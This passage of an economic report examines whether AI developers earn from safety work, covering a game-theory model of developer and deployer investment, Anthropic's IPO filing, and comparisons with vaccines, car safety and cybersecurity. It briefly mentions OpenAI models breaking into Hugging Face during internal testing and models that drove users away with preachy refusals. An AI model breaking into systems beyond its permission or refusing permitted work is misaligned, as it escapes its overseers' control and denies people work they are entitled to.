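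InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test, and about 25% fewer toxic answers when users asked it to be respectful. But when users asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. The contractors who ranked answers for its training had put helpfulness to the user first. Customers paid for a model that did what they asked, so OpenAI's income from the training method did not depend on how much harm it prevented. OpenAI had also published the method, and its rivals soon used it.

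### One developer and its business customers

A developer that sells to businesses can earn from safety because a model that causes fewer accidents is worth more to them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much of that gain reaches the developer. He imagines one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. A chatbot may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then pays in fines or lost reputation. Events happen in this order:

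1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model. Tsoy measures this as an amount of training data, n, and counts the model's original safety as one unit.
2. The developer bargains with each agency separately over a fee for access. Its bargaining power, φ, is the share of the gain from a deal that it can obtain.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training, k, to add with its own data.
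4. The agencies compete for customers.

Each sale then costs an agency:

**cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β**

Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the cost of accidents with the original model, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. The last term, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's data carries over to the agencies' tasks. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the developer's data help an agency as much as 10 units of its own.

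The agencies tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from rivals. The rivals also invest to reduce accidents, so much of what each would gain from the others cancels out.

Under Tsoy's formulas, if β is 1 and the agencies' services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), two agencies would each aim for about 15% more safety training than maximises industry profit, and ten agencies would each aim for twice the profit-maximising amount. Each of the ten would still aim for a third less than each of the two, because competition also leaves each agency with fewer sales and lower margins. Industry profit leaves out any harm to travellers that the agencies don't pay for, so the travellers may want all of the extra safety.

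### Why the developer invests too little

Suppose the developer could spend $1.5 million on safety training that would let each of ten agencies cut its own safety spending by $200,000. The agencies would save $2 million, so the industry would gain $500,000. But if φ is 0.5, the developer could raise its fees by a total of only $1 million, half of what the agencies save, and would lose $500,000. Together, the agencies would be willing to cover that loss, but each bargains alone, after the developer has decided how much to spend.

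The size of the shortfall follows from the developer's choice of n. While the agencies are still doing some training of their own, an extra unit of the developer's data saves each of them λρn^(ρ−1), where λ is the price of a unit of their own data. With m agencies, the developer collects φ times the total saving. It stops when that equals λₚ, the price of a unit of its own data:

**φ × m × λ × ρ × n^(ρ−1) = λₚ**

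The best level for the industry comes from the same equation without φ, because the industry as a whole keeps all of the saving. Solving both equations for n and dividing one answer by the other cancels everything except φ and ρ. Under subscription fees, the developer's level as a share of the industry's best level is therefore:

**φ^(1/(1−ρ))**

If both φ and ρ are 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the developer invests a quarter of the best amount. Other values give these shares:

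| Developer's bargaining power | Data carries over poorly (ρ = 0.2) | Data carries over fairly well (ρ = 0.5) | Data carries over very well (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 42% | 25% | 3% |
| φ = 0.8 | 76% | 64% | 33% |

The shortfall is largest when the developer's safety training is most widely useful. If the training data carries over very well, each extra unit is worth almost as much as the one before, so the industry would want a lot of it. A developer that receives only half the benefit stops adding data much earlier.

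When the developer does less safety training in this case, the agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots are just as safe. Suppose ten agencies each want eight units of safety, all data costs the same, and φ and ρ are 0.5. The developer chooses 6.25 units, which are worth 2.5 to each agency, and each agency adds 5.5. At the level that is best for the industry, the developer would choose 25 units and each agency would add only three. The developer's choice makes the industry pay about 12% more for the same safety, because ten agencies repeat work that the developer could have done once.

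If the agencies do no safety training of their own, the developer's investment determines how safe the chatbots are. The developer may invest less or more than the amount that maximizes the industry's profit, depending on how fiercely the agencies compete. With φ at 0.5 and services as similar as before, it would invest too little with two agencies and too much with ten.

Developers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, which raises an agency's cost for each sale. With ten agencies and the same assumptions, charging this way would cut the developer's safety training from 25% of the industry's best level to about 17%. Tsoy finds that subscriptions are better for both the developer's profit and its investment in safety.

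### What Tsoy leaves out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. He considers small, frequent accidents that become steadily rarer with more training data, and he assumes that agencies pay for the accidents they cause. An agency would pay for far less safety against a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, for the same reason as the judgment-proof companies described earlier. His result that competing deployers buy plenty of safety therefore applies to bad legal advice but not to engineered pandemics.

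His main version has a single developer. In an appendix he adds rivals and finds that they lower the fees but don't change the amount of safety training, as long as switching between developers is costly. If switching were free, competition would cut prices until no developer made a profit from its customers. Developers may then earn nothing from safety training that every serious developer has to provide.

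In the main version, the developer also pays nothing when an accident happens, and its reputation doesn't suffer. Tsoy relaxes this in another appendix. If a court moved part of an agency's existing liability to the developer, the developer would recover the cost through higher fees, and nobody's safety spending or profit would change. Liability added to what the agencies already bear would increase safety training if training could prevent most of the accidents. If it couldn't, the added liability would mainly make the business less profitable and could reduce safety spending.

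Tsoy does not estimate φ or ρ from real contracts. Bargaining power probably varies widely among customers, because some are very large. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two companies, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Either could demand better terms than a travel agency could.

### Safety and quality as reasons to buy

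Anthropic is the best test of whether customers reward safety, because its founders left OpenAI partly over what they thought was too much emphasis on commercial products. In an interview summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, the company's president said, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". This could be true even if no one would pay extra for a safer product.

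There is some evidence that safety wins sales. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model, Claude, was more secure than its competitors. Independent safety tests supported that view. Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, but its customers had no such stake, and banks and hospitals are harmed directly when a chatbot leaks a record.

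A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes the survey's numbers. Anthropic also had slightly higher sales to companies that build on its models, at $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion, according to figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025.

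But market share can't show why customers chose Claude, and many gave reasons that had little to do with safety. The design company Figma picked it for writing code. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations. Kahn judged that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better.

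Claude also cost considerably more than rival models, so Anthropic was earning a premium of some kind. Most companies were willing to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on important tasks, according to Kahn, who expected this to change as models became more alike. A premium for safety would last longer only if rivals found safety harder to copy than accuracy.

Anthropic's executives reply that reliability and safety are almost the same thing. Kate Jensen, who runs the company's business in the Americas, said that many customers prefer Claude because it does what they ask and seldom invents facts. Human feedback improved these same qualities in 2022, and the executives' claim fits the small, frequent failures in Tsoy's model. It applies much less to work that stops a model from helping to make a weapon, which a clinical trials department would never notice.

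A cleaner test would offer similar companies the same model with different safeguards at different prices. If buyers paid $105 for a version with a safeguard and $100 for an otherwise identical one without it, the premium would be 5%. Comparing Claude with a rival's model doesn't isolate the value of safeguards, because the models also differ in other ways.

### What the stock market filing adds

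Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September, up from about 950 in the previous 12 months. The company's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, much smaller than a year earlier.

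A developer can therefore spend heavily on safety and still grow very quickly, but Anthropic's growth seems to have followed the quality of its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. His figures imply about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so revenue had grown nearly 150% the quarter before. He attributes the slowdown mainly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI released a strong one, and to problems over data retention. A company this size would have slowed down eventually, but Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent the slowdown.

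If even 5% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers' confidence in its safety, that premium would be worth about $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Gartner expects all companies together to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026. Developers may therefore already earn more from safety than the vendors who sell it separately, though no one records that income. Such a premium would support the weak form of the claim, but it would grow with sales of Claude, regardless of how much danger Anthropic's safety work removed.

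Avoiding its own losses may be worth even more to the company. Press estimates of Anthropic's value range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion in assets gained $50 million a year from halving a 1% yearly risk of a $5 trillion disaster. A developer worth $1.5 trillion would gain up to $7.5 billion a year from the same work if victims were certain to win in court and its managers believed the estimate. If victims won only one case in ten, it would still gain $750 million. A developer therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent disasters as it becomes more valuable, although one worth $1.5 trillion would still bear less than a third of the losses in this example.

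Insurance wouldn't weaken that incentive much. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large for it to insure against. It also said it might have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense if it discovered a dangerous ability after release.

Part of the benefit of preventing an incident would go to rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Suppose an incident at one developer would cost that developer $20 billion in market value and each of four rivals $5 billion. Work that cut the yearly chance of such an incident by one percentage point would be worth $200 million a year to the developer and another $200 million a year to its rivals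 combined, who would pay nothing for it.

These warnings are only moderate evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. Companies going public often list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists are common. Still, SpaceX listed only 38 pages of risks, and Anthropic also reported a costly decision to delay training a powerful model because of security concerns.

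### Two safety decisions and their price

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Dempsey notes that OpenAI got the contract. Limits on dangerous uses are safety work under this report's definition, so a large customer punished a developer for its safety work.

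Anthropic's public positions on safety may cost it more than one contract. It told investors that they could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. But hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting its stand. Its revenue also more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so any business customers it lost were few compared with those it gained.

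Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public is harder to price. The company announced the decision in April 2026, saying that the model had discovered a dangerous number of zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, cites this as evidence that such risks are no longer hypothetical. Most of the people the decision protected used other companies' software and paid Anthropic nothing for the protection.

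Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned from releasing Mythos publicly, an amount outsiders can't calculate. It may also have benefited, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. Its sales grew very quickly that quarter, but it was also selling other models, so the growth doesn't show whether withholding Mythos helped or hurt.

Two months later the White House shut Mythos down because of a warning from Amazon, Fortune reported in June. At the end of that month the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models. If a developer needs government permission to sell, proof of safety (U in the earlier formula) could easily be worth more to it than any premium customers would pay voluntarily.

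Some of the safeguards caused a backlash among customers the same month, and Anthropic then promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests because of national security concerns. This made the product worse for those users, so Anthropic may have had to accept lower sales to keep the safeguards.

### Dempsey's case that safety is a cost

That backlash fits Dempsey's view that preachy models drove users away. He also says that safety advocates failed to sell safety to businesses as a premium feature, and so lost the argument inside AI developers too. A safety team's cost is easy to measure, but the team guards against risks that "nobody can yet prove exist". It also competes with other teams for computing power.

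Delay is probably the largest cost of safety work. CNAS expects a better model, and a free one of similar quality, to appear within months of a leading model's release, so a developer can charge high prices for a leading model only briefly. Suppose a new coding model would lead the market for 16 weeks and earn an extra $4 billion. If four more weeks of safety testing delayed its release while a rival launched on schedule, the developer would lose about $1 billion. According to Dempsey, developers' revenue growth also depends on the uses where safety review is slowest, such as autonomous agents and models that run critical infrastructure.

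Delaying a new model is harder to afford when a developer has large fixed bills. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. That is an average of up to about $6.7 billion a month, although some of the agreements are conditional. Anthropic would owe much of this whether or not it had a new model to sell, and it earns most of its money when customers use its models.

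Dempsey's best evidence is that developers have weakened their safety commitments as competition has grown. Anthropic removed the promise of a hard pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, to keep its momentum. OpenAI shut its "AGI readiness" team in 2024. Dempsey implies that developers would not need to back out of their promises if safety were profitable. They may have had other reasons for doing so, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also described safety as a commercial burden, telling an interviewer that the company makes things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff", as Fortune (2026) reported.

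Dempsey allows for two ways safety might still pay. Google could suffer more than its rivals from a disaster, because politicians might use one to break the company up. Staff also care about safety, and Anthropic loses noticeably fewer of them than other developers do. If its reputation for safety kept an extra 2% of its 5,300 employees from leaving each year, and replacing each one cost $2 million, Anthropic would save $212 million a year. Dempsey expects this advantage to last only 12 to 18 months, as AI takes over more of the work that gives safety researchers their bargaining power.

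### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that safety does more than slow a company down, because a successful, careful developer can start a "race to the top" in which rivals have to match its standards. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December and Google DeepMind published one the following May, though governments were pressing them too. Anthropic has since loosened its policy, and developers could also follow one another in loosening their standards.

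A successful race to the top would make safety less profitable for the company that started it. If Anthropic charged a 5% premium for being the safest developer and its rivals caught up, customers would have no reason to keep paying it. The public would be safer, but the leader would capture none of the gain. A developer that wanted a race to the top would publish its safety work, even though making that work hard to copy would be more profitable.

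Anthropic's S-1 warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect competition alone to make other developers adopt them. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will host outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. This would make sense if testing costs a developer little and slowing down alone costs it a lot.

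Dempsey thinks public shareholders will end whatever is left of the race. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, gives a reason to doubt this. Directors of Delaware companies can already put safety first if they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Anthropic's founders will also keep a majority of the votes on most questions. But Weiss thinks people who supply a company's money or computing power can sway its decisions without holding any votes. Anthropic has spending commitments that depend on rapid growth.

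### Which customers ask for safety

The amount of safety that AI developers can sell depends on their customers. CNAS distinguishes four markets for AI and argues that demand for safety in each depends on how much of the possible harm its customers would bear.

| Market | What makes the customer want safety | What the customer may overlook or resist |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Legal duties, reputation, failures in their own operations | Harm to people they have no dealings with |
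| Consumers | Risks to their own personal information | Wider risks, such as attacks on shared systems |
| Governments | Responsibility for public safety, need for reliable military systems | Limits on surveillance or military uses |
| The developer itself | Damage to its own business | Risks that no outsider can examine |

Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease, who wrote the paper, are most hopeful about business customers. AI insiders generally expect these customers to become the largest source of revenue, and a cautious hospital or power company wants to understand a model before trusting it with decisions. Developers might then compete to show that their models are reliable, and Gertz and Kilcrease expect "imperfect but nonetheless positive" side effects for national security. Hobbhahn similarly hopes that everyday customers will pay for protection against extreme dangers.

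Businesses often can't tell which model is safer. Developers publish a model card describing each new model's abilities and tests, but every developer uses its own format and writes mainly for technical readers. A hospital comparing two scheduling agents would struggle to learn from the cards which one is more likely to leak a patient's record. Gertz and Kilcrease think such buyers may end up with a riskier product than they wanted, or buy nothing. At the time of their paper, only 18% of US businesses used AI in any part of their work, according to Census Bureau surveys.

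This lowers c, the share of a claimed safety improvement that the buyer believes. If a hospital would pay an extra $50,000 a year for a safer agent but believes only a fifth of the claimed improvement, the developer can charge at most $10,000 extra. The developer might earn more by making its evidence easier to compare than by making the agent safer. But comparable evidence would also help any rival whose agent was safer.

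Consumers create less demand for safety than businesses do. They may worry about hackers stealing their own data, but a chatbot that makes attacks on other people easier doesn't directly harm them. Companies that rely on advertising also gain from keeping users engaged. Anthropic told investors that people who use Claude at home often persuade their employers to buy it. A developer that wants to win business customers this way has a reason to please individual users, including those who dislike refusals.

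Governments are the customers most likely to care about catastrophes, since they would have to deal with one. They can also write safety requirements into their contracts, and other buyers may then adopt those requirements. But governments can also use their power as customers to weaken safeguards. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted a reliable model with fewer restrictions.

When a developer uses its own models internally, no customer is asking for safeguards. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, and Anthropic told investors that this kind of research could outpace its ability to test the results. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally at the time. Gertz and Kilcrease think that a company may invest less in safeguards for a model it never plans to sell, and they recommend that governments require developers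 to disclose the most serious risks of such models.

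## What share of the value other safety industries kept

Nobody can yet calculate what share of the value of AI safety work its sellers keep, because nobody knows how much harm the work has prevented. For several older safety industries, economists have estimated both what the work was worth and what the sellers received.

### Nordhaus's 2.2%

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations as profit beyond a normal return on capital. This is the best-known estimate of the share innovators keep, and it covers the whole economy, not just safety.

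Nordhaus modelled an innovation as a cut in the cost of production. The innovator can hold its price near the old cost and keep the difference until rivals copy the technology and the price falls. Its share of the saving therefore depends on how much it keeps at first and how quickly that portion shrinks. He estimated this from US data on productivity, prices and profits outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of their gains, profits should have risen sharply whenever productivity grew quickly, but they hardly did. He put the initial share at around 7% and judged that it shrinks by about 20% a year.

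Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 million every year from now on. The innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million a year after ten years. At a discount rate of 9%, chosen for this illustration, the savings are worth about $1.1 billion today and the innovator's share about $24 million, or 2.2%.

The 2.2% estimate measures profit, so it is closer to a measure of the value captured than of the share captured. It also misses most of what safety work produces, because prevented deaths barely show up in productivity figures. It includes gains from public research and better management, which no inventor could have charged for. A company with a specific product can probably expect to keep more than 2.2%.

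A year later, Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. The title refers to an alchemist who learns to make gold and expects gold to stay expensive. Nordhaus blamed this mistake for the 1990s bubble in technology shares. Investors who expect safety companies to earn in proportion to the danger they remove could be making the same mistake.

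Newer work finds a larger share for innovators, though it measures something different. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) compares the return on research and development to society with the return to the company that paid for it. The social return is 6.24 times the company's return when measured by people's welfare and 2.62 times under an accounting method based on output, so the company receives 16% of the social return by the first measure and 38% by the second. The difference comes mainly from how each method treats sales that the innovator takes from its rivals.

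### Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines are a clear example of a product that prevented enormous harm. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated that factories able to make three billion courses a year were worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or more than $5,800 per course. Governments were then paying $6–$40 per course, between 0.1% and 0.7% of that value.

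Those figures are averages, and the first courses were worth the most. An extra billion courses of yearly capacity would have been worth $576–$989 per course, depending on how soon the capacity was ready. Even at $40 a course, a manufacturer would have received at most 7% of that value.

Much of the value came from speed, which the contracts barely rewarded. If all three billion vaccine courses of capacity had been ready in January 2021, instead of half of it in April, the world would have gained another $1.3 trillion. But a company paid by the course earns the same whether it fills an order in three months or twelve, and a slower factory is cheaper to build. Castillo and colleagues recommended paying for capacity instead.

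Carsten Fink, the chief economist of the World Intellectual Property Organization, made a fuller calculation. Fink (2022), in *Calculating private and social returns to COVID-19 vaccine innovation*, compared the pandemic with an imagined one that lasted three years without vaccines. He valued the benefit at $70.5 trillion:

- $33.6 trillion for 11.2 million lives saved, at $3 million each;
- $25.5 trillion for 142 million cases of long Covid avoided;
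- $11.4 trillion for economic output that lockdowns would have destroyed.

He expected the makers to earn $130.5 billion, or 0.19% of the vaccines' value, by vaccinating 5.9 billion people at an average of $22.10 each. After manufacturing costs, they would keep $79.6 billion, or 0.11%.

Fink calls this an "informed thought experiment", and the long Covid figure is the least certain part, because he had no direct evidence of what avoiding a case is worth. But the makers' share stays small under any reasonable assumptions. Even if the vaccines had only restored lost output, the makers' revenue would have been 1.1% of the benefit.

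*COVID-19 Biopharmaceutical Innovation and Industry Appropriation* (Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the vaccines were worth $2.3–$12.5 trillion in the United States alone, depending on how many more people would have died and how much the economy would have shrunk without them. It puts the makers' share at 0.2–2.6%. The upper end relies on a revenue total of $56.7 billion, but the company figures listed beside it add up to about $24 billion. Using the $25.6 billion that the federal government spent instead gives a range of 0.2–1.1%. Two of the researchers had funding from the drug maker Regeneron, which benefits from evidence that the industry keeps little.

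### The contracts that set the vaccine price

The US government agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose for its first 100 million doses in July 2020, and Moderna $15.25 a dose in August, according to *How Much Could COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the U.S. After Commercialization?*, by the health-policy research group KFF. Neither company had finished its trials. By the summer of 2022, when the government bought updated boosters, Pfizer's price had risen to $30.48 and Moderna's to $26.36. Across 11 purchases and 1.2 billion doses, the government paid an average of $20.69 a dose.

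These prices reflected the cost of production, the risk that a vaccine would fail, competition among several companies for orders, and what governments considered a fair price. AstraZeneca said it was selling its vaccine at cost, so it had chosen to keep almost none of the value.

COVID-19 vaccine prices rose after the emergency ended. CDC's *Adult COVID-19 Vaccine Price List* (2026) gives private-sector prices of $141.80 for Moderna's vaccine and $169.84 for Pfizer's, about nine times what the government first paid, though insurers may get discounts. The CDC, the US public health agency, pays $79.42 and $91.75 under its own contracts. Most people had some immunity by the time prices rose, so a dose prevented much less harm than in 2021. The makers therefore charged their highest prices when a dose was worth least to society, which is the opposite of what the strong form of the claim predicts.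 Far fewer people now want the vaccine.

The vaccines were still an excellent business. If the makers spent $20 billion of their own on research and factories, on top of the $6.6 billion of mostly public research funding that Fink could document, their $79.6 billion would be about three times the total cost, so the weak form of the claim holds easily here.

Makers of other medicines kept a much larger share of their products' value. Philipson and colleagues collected earlier estimates, which vary with both the method and the product. Makers kept 1.8% of the value of routine vaccines against 14 childhood diseases in the United States and about 24% of the value of statins, which lower cholesterol. For HIV drugs, one study found 5% and another 44%. A further study found that producers kept 20–43% while their patent lasted and 1% after it expired.

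### Whether car buyers paid for safety

Ford tried to sell safety in its 1956 models, which had stronger door locks and a steering wheel designed to reduce injuries to the driver's chest. Seat belts were a $9 option, according to the Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. About one buyer in seven ordered them, more than Ford had expected. At that rate, seat belts would have brought in $1.3 million on a million cars.

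Ford's 1956 safety campaign didn't raise its sales, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. That conclusion went further than the evidence, since Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet that year, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*. A minority of buyers would pay a little for safety and the rest ignored it. That could have supported a modest seat belt business, but most cars would have gone without belts.

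Three years later the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point belt that nearly every car now has. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says that it immediately opened its patent to all car makers, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to around 1963. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, in which the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. The study helped persuade the US government to require such belts in front seats, and so helped create a market for all manufacturers' belts.

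Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the three-point seat belt with saving at least a million people. At Fink's $3 million per life, that is worth $3 trillion, and Volvo earned no licence fees from it. Volvo's reputation for safety must have sold some cars, but nobody has worked out how many. Charging for the patent would not have raised Volvo's share much, because the patent would have expired by about 1980 and belts have gone on saving lives since.

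### Who earned the money once safety was compulsory

Federal safety standards for new cars began in 1968. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), written for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, adds up the effects of these standards from 1968 to 2019. Car buyers paid an estimated $1.05 trillion for the safety equipment, including extra fuel to carry the added weight. Earlier studies had taken the equipment apart to estimate how much each piece added to a car's price. The benefits came to $17.3 trillion, most of it the value people place on avoiding death and injury.

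The captured share was therefore at most 6%, and slightly less without the fuel spending, which went to oil companies. If the benefits included only savings on measurable costs such as medical care, lost work and damaged cars, they would be $3.7 trillion and the share would be 28%.

Manufacturers fitted some of this equipment voluntarily. Those features account for 44% of the cost, so buyers paid for a lot of safety that the law had not yet required, although some manufacturers may have been preparing for rules they expected. Sellers received up to 7% of the value of the voluntary features and 5% of the value of the compulsory ones. The standards greatly increased equipment sales but not the sellers' share of the value.

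The equipment also became more valuable without earning its makers more money. As more Americans wore seat belts, belts sold years earlier saved more lives. In 2019, the benefits of all the equipment were 23 times its cost.

Parts suppliers, car makers and dealers divided the $1.05 trillion. Autoliv, the largest supplier of airbags and seat belts, had sales of about $10.4 billion in 2024 and kept roughly 9% as operating profit. If all of them had earned that margin on their part of the money, their combined profit would have been about 0.5% of the social value. Although the law required airbags, Takata, once one of Autoliv's main rivals, went bankrupt in 2017 after its airbag inflators exploded and killed people.

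Crash ratings captured an even smaller share of their value than the equipment did. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimated how many more people would have died if the proportion of cars with a "good" rating had stayed where it was when each test began. The estimate was 48,352 lives saved from 1999 to 2024, worth $538 billion. Insurers had given the institute $600 million, or 0.1% of that. The researchers were evaluating their own employer, and they didn't subtract what car makers spent on stronger designs. Some of these lives probably also appear in the NHTSA total. But even if the ratings had done a tenth as much good, the institute's income would have been only about 1% of the value.

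### Cybersecurity spending and losses

Cybersecurity is the comparison AI safety investors like best, but it is also the one where the share of value the industry kept is hardest to estimate. Gartner estimated that the world spent about $193 billion on information security in 2024, and insurers collect about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums. Calculating the share also requires an estimate of the harm prevented, and cybercrime estimates cover only the losses that still occurred.

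Even those estimates differ widely. CSIS and the security company McAfee put the world's losses from cybercrime at $945 billion in 2020. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm that publishes for the security industry, predicted $10.5 trillion for 2025. Security spending in 2024 equaled 20% of the first figure and less than 2% of the second. Cyber insurance premiums equaled 1.7% of the first and 0.15% of the second.

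Many loss estimates come from surveys, which can be badly wrong. In 2011, Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley showed how much a single answer can matter. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that adds $50 to the average loss per person. In an estimate for 200 million adults, that one answer adds $10 billion, whether or not it is true.

Reported losses are more reliable but cover much less. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $3.5 billion in losses in 2019 and $16.6 billion in 2024, nearly a fivefold increase. Gartner's figures for security spending rose by about 60% over the same period. This gap is weak evidence that security spending doesn't respond to danger, because many victims never complain to the FBI, and much of the reported loss came from investment scams and other frauds against individuals, which a company's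 firewall doesn't stop.

Economic theory suggests that a buyer's own losses should limit what it spends on protection. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled a company deciding how much to spend on data protection. Under their assumptions, it should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection. A company that expects to lose $1 million a year without protection should spend at most about $370,000, however much its customers would lose if their records leaked.

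### The shares side by side

| Industry | Social value | Seller income | Share | What created demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US innovation outside farming, 1948–2001 | Lower production costs | Profits above a normal return | 2.2% | Ordinary customers |
| Covid-19 vaccines, worldwide | $70.5 trillion | $130.5 billion revenue | 0.19% | Government purchases |
| Covid-19 vaccines, United States | $2.3–$12.5 trillion | $25.6 billion revenue | 0.2–1.1% | Federal purchases before approval |
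| Childhood vaccines, United States | $184 billion | $3.4 billion profit | 1.8% | Official recommendations |
| Statins, 1987–2008 | No dollar figure here | Part not kept by consumers | 24% | Patients at risk and their insurers |
| Car safety equipment, United States, 1968–2019 | $17.3 trillion | Up to $1.05 trillion revenue | At most 6% | Federal standards and some voluntary fitting |
| Volvo's three-point belt | At least a million lives | No licence fees | 0% | Car makers' own choice, then law |
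| Crash ratings, 1999–2024 | $538 billion | $600 million from insurers | 0.1% | Insurers' wish for fewer claims |
| Cybersecurity | Unknown | $193 billion revenue in 2024 | Unknown | Buyers' own losses and data-protection law |

The rows mix revenue with profit, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between 0.2% and 24% is too large to be explained by that mix.

### What separates the high shares from the low ones

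Patents help a company keep more of the value it creates, but only while they last and only if the company enforces them. Drug makers kept 20–43% of the value of their drugs under patent and 1% afterwards. Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt patent for free. Covid vaccine makers also had patents but kept well under 1% of the worldwide value, so legal protection alone is not enough.

The Covid vaccine makers also had the kind of customer an AI safety seller would want. Governments bore a large part of the pandemic's losses, spending around $1.5 trillion a month on support, according to an IMF estimate that Castillo and colleagues cite. After the trials, there was no reasonable doubt that the vaccines worked. In the formula used earlier, i and c were both high, but there was a collapse in b, the seller's share of what the work is worth to the buyer.

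Most proposals for making AI safety profitable, such as stricter liability and better evaluation, aim to raise i or c. They would increase what customers were willing to pay, but competition and production costs would still strongly influence the price, so sellers could end up with a small part of a larger sum. If the danger became urgent, sellers would also face the same political pressure as vaccine makers, because the public won't tolerate a company charging thousands of dollars per person for protection from a disaster.

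Makers kept a larger share of the value when the person paying was the one who would suffer the harm. Someone who takes a statin is mainly protecting their own heart, and the maker kept about a quarter of the value. A childhood vaccine also protects other children, and its makers kept a share less than a tenth as large. Part of the difference must come from how governments buy vaccines, rather than from who would suffer the harm.

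Safety results that buyers can see help a seller find customers, but they don't guarantee it a large share of the value. Crash ratings let buyers compare cars that looked equally solid in the showroom. By 2022, though, nearly every car had a good rating for roof strength, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety stopped the test. Stronger roofs still save lives, but no manufacturer can charge extra for them when its rivals' cars have them too.

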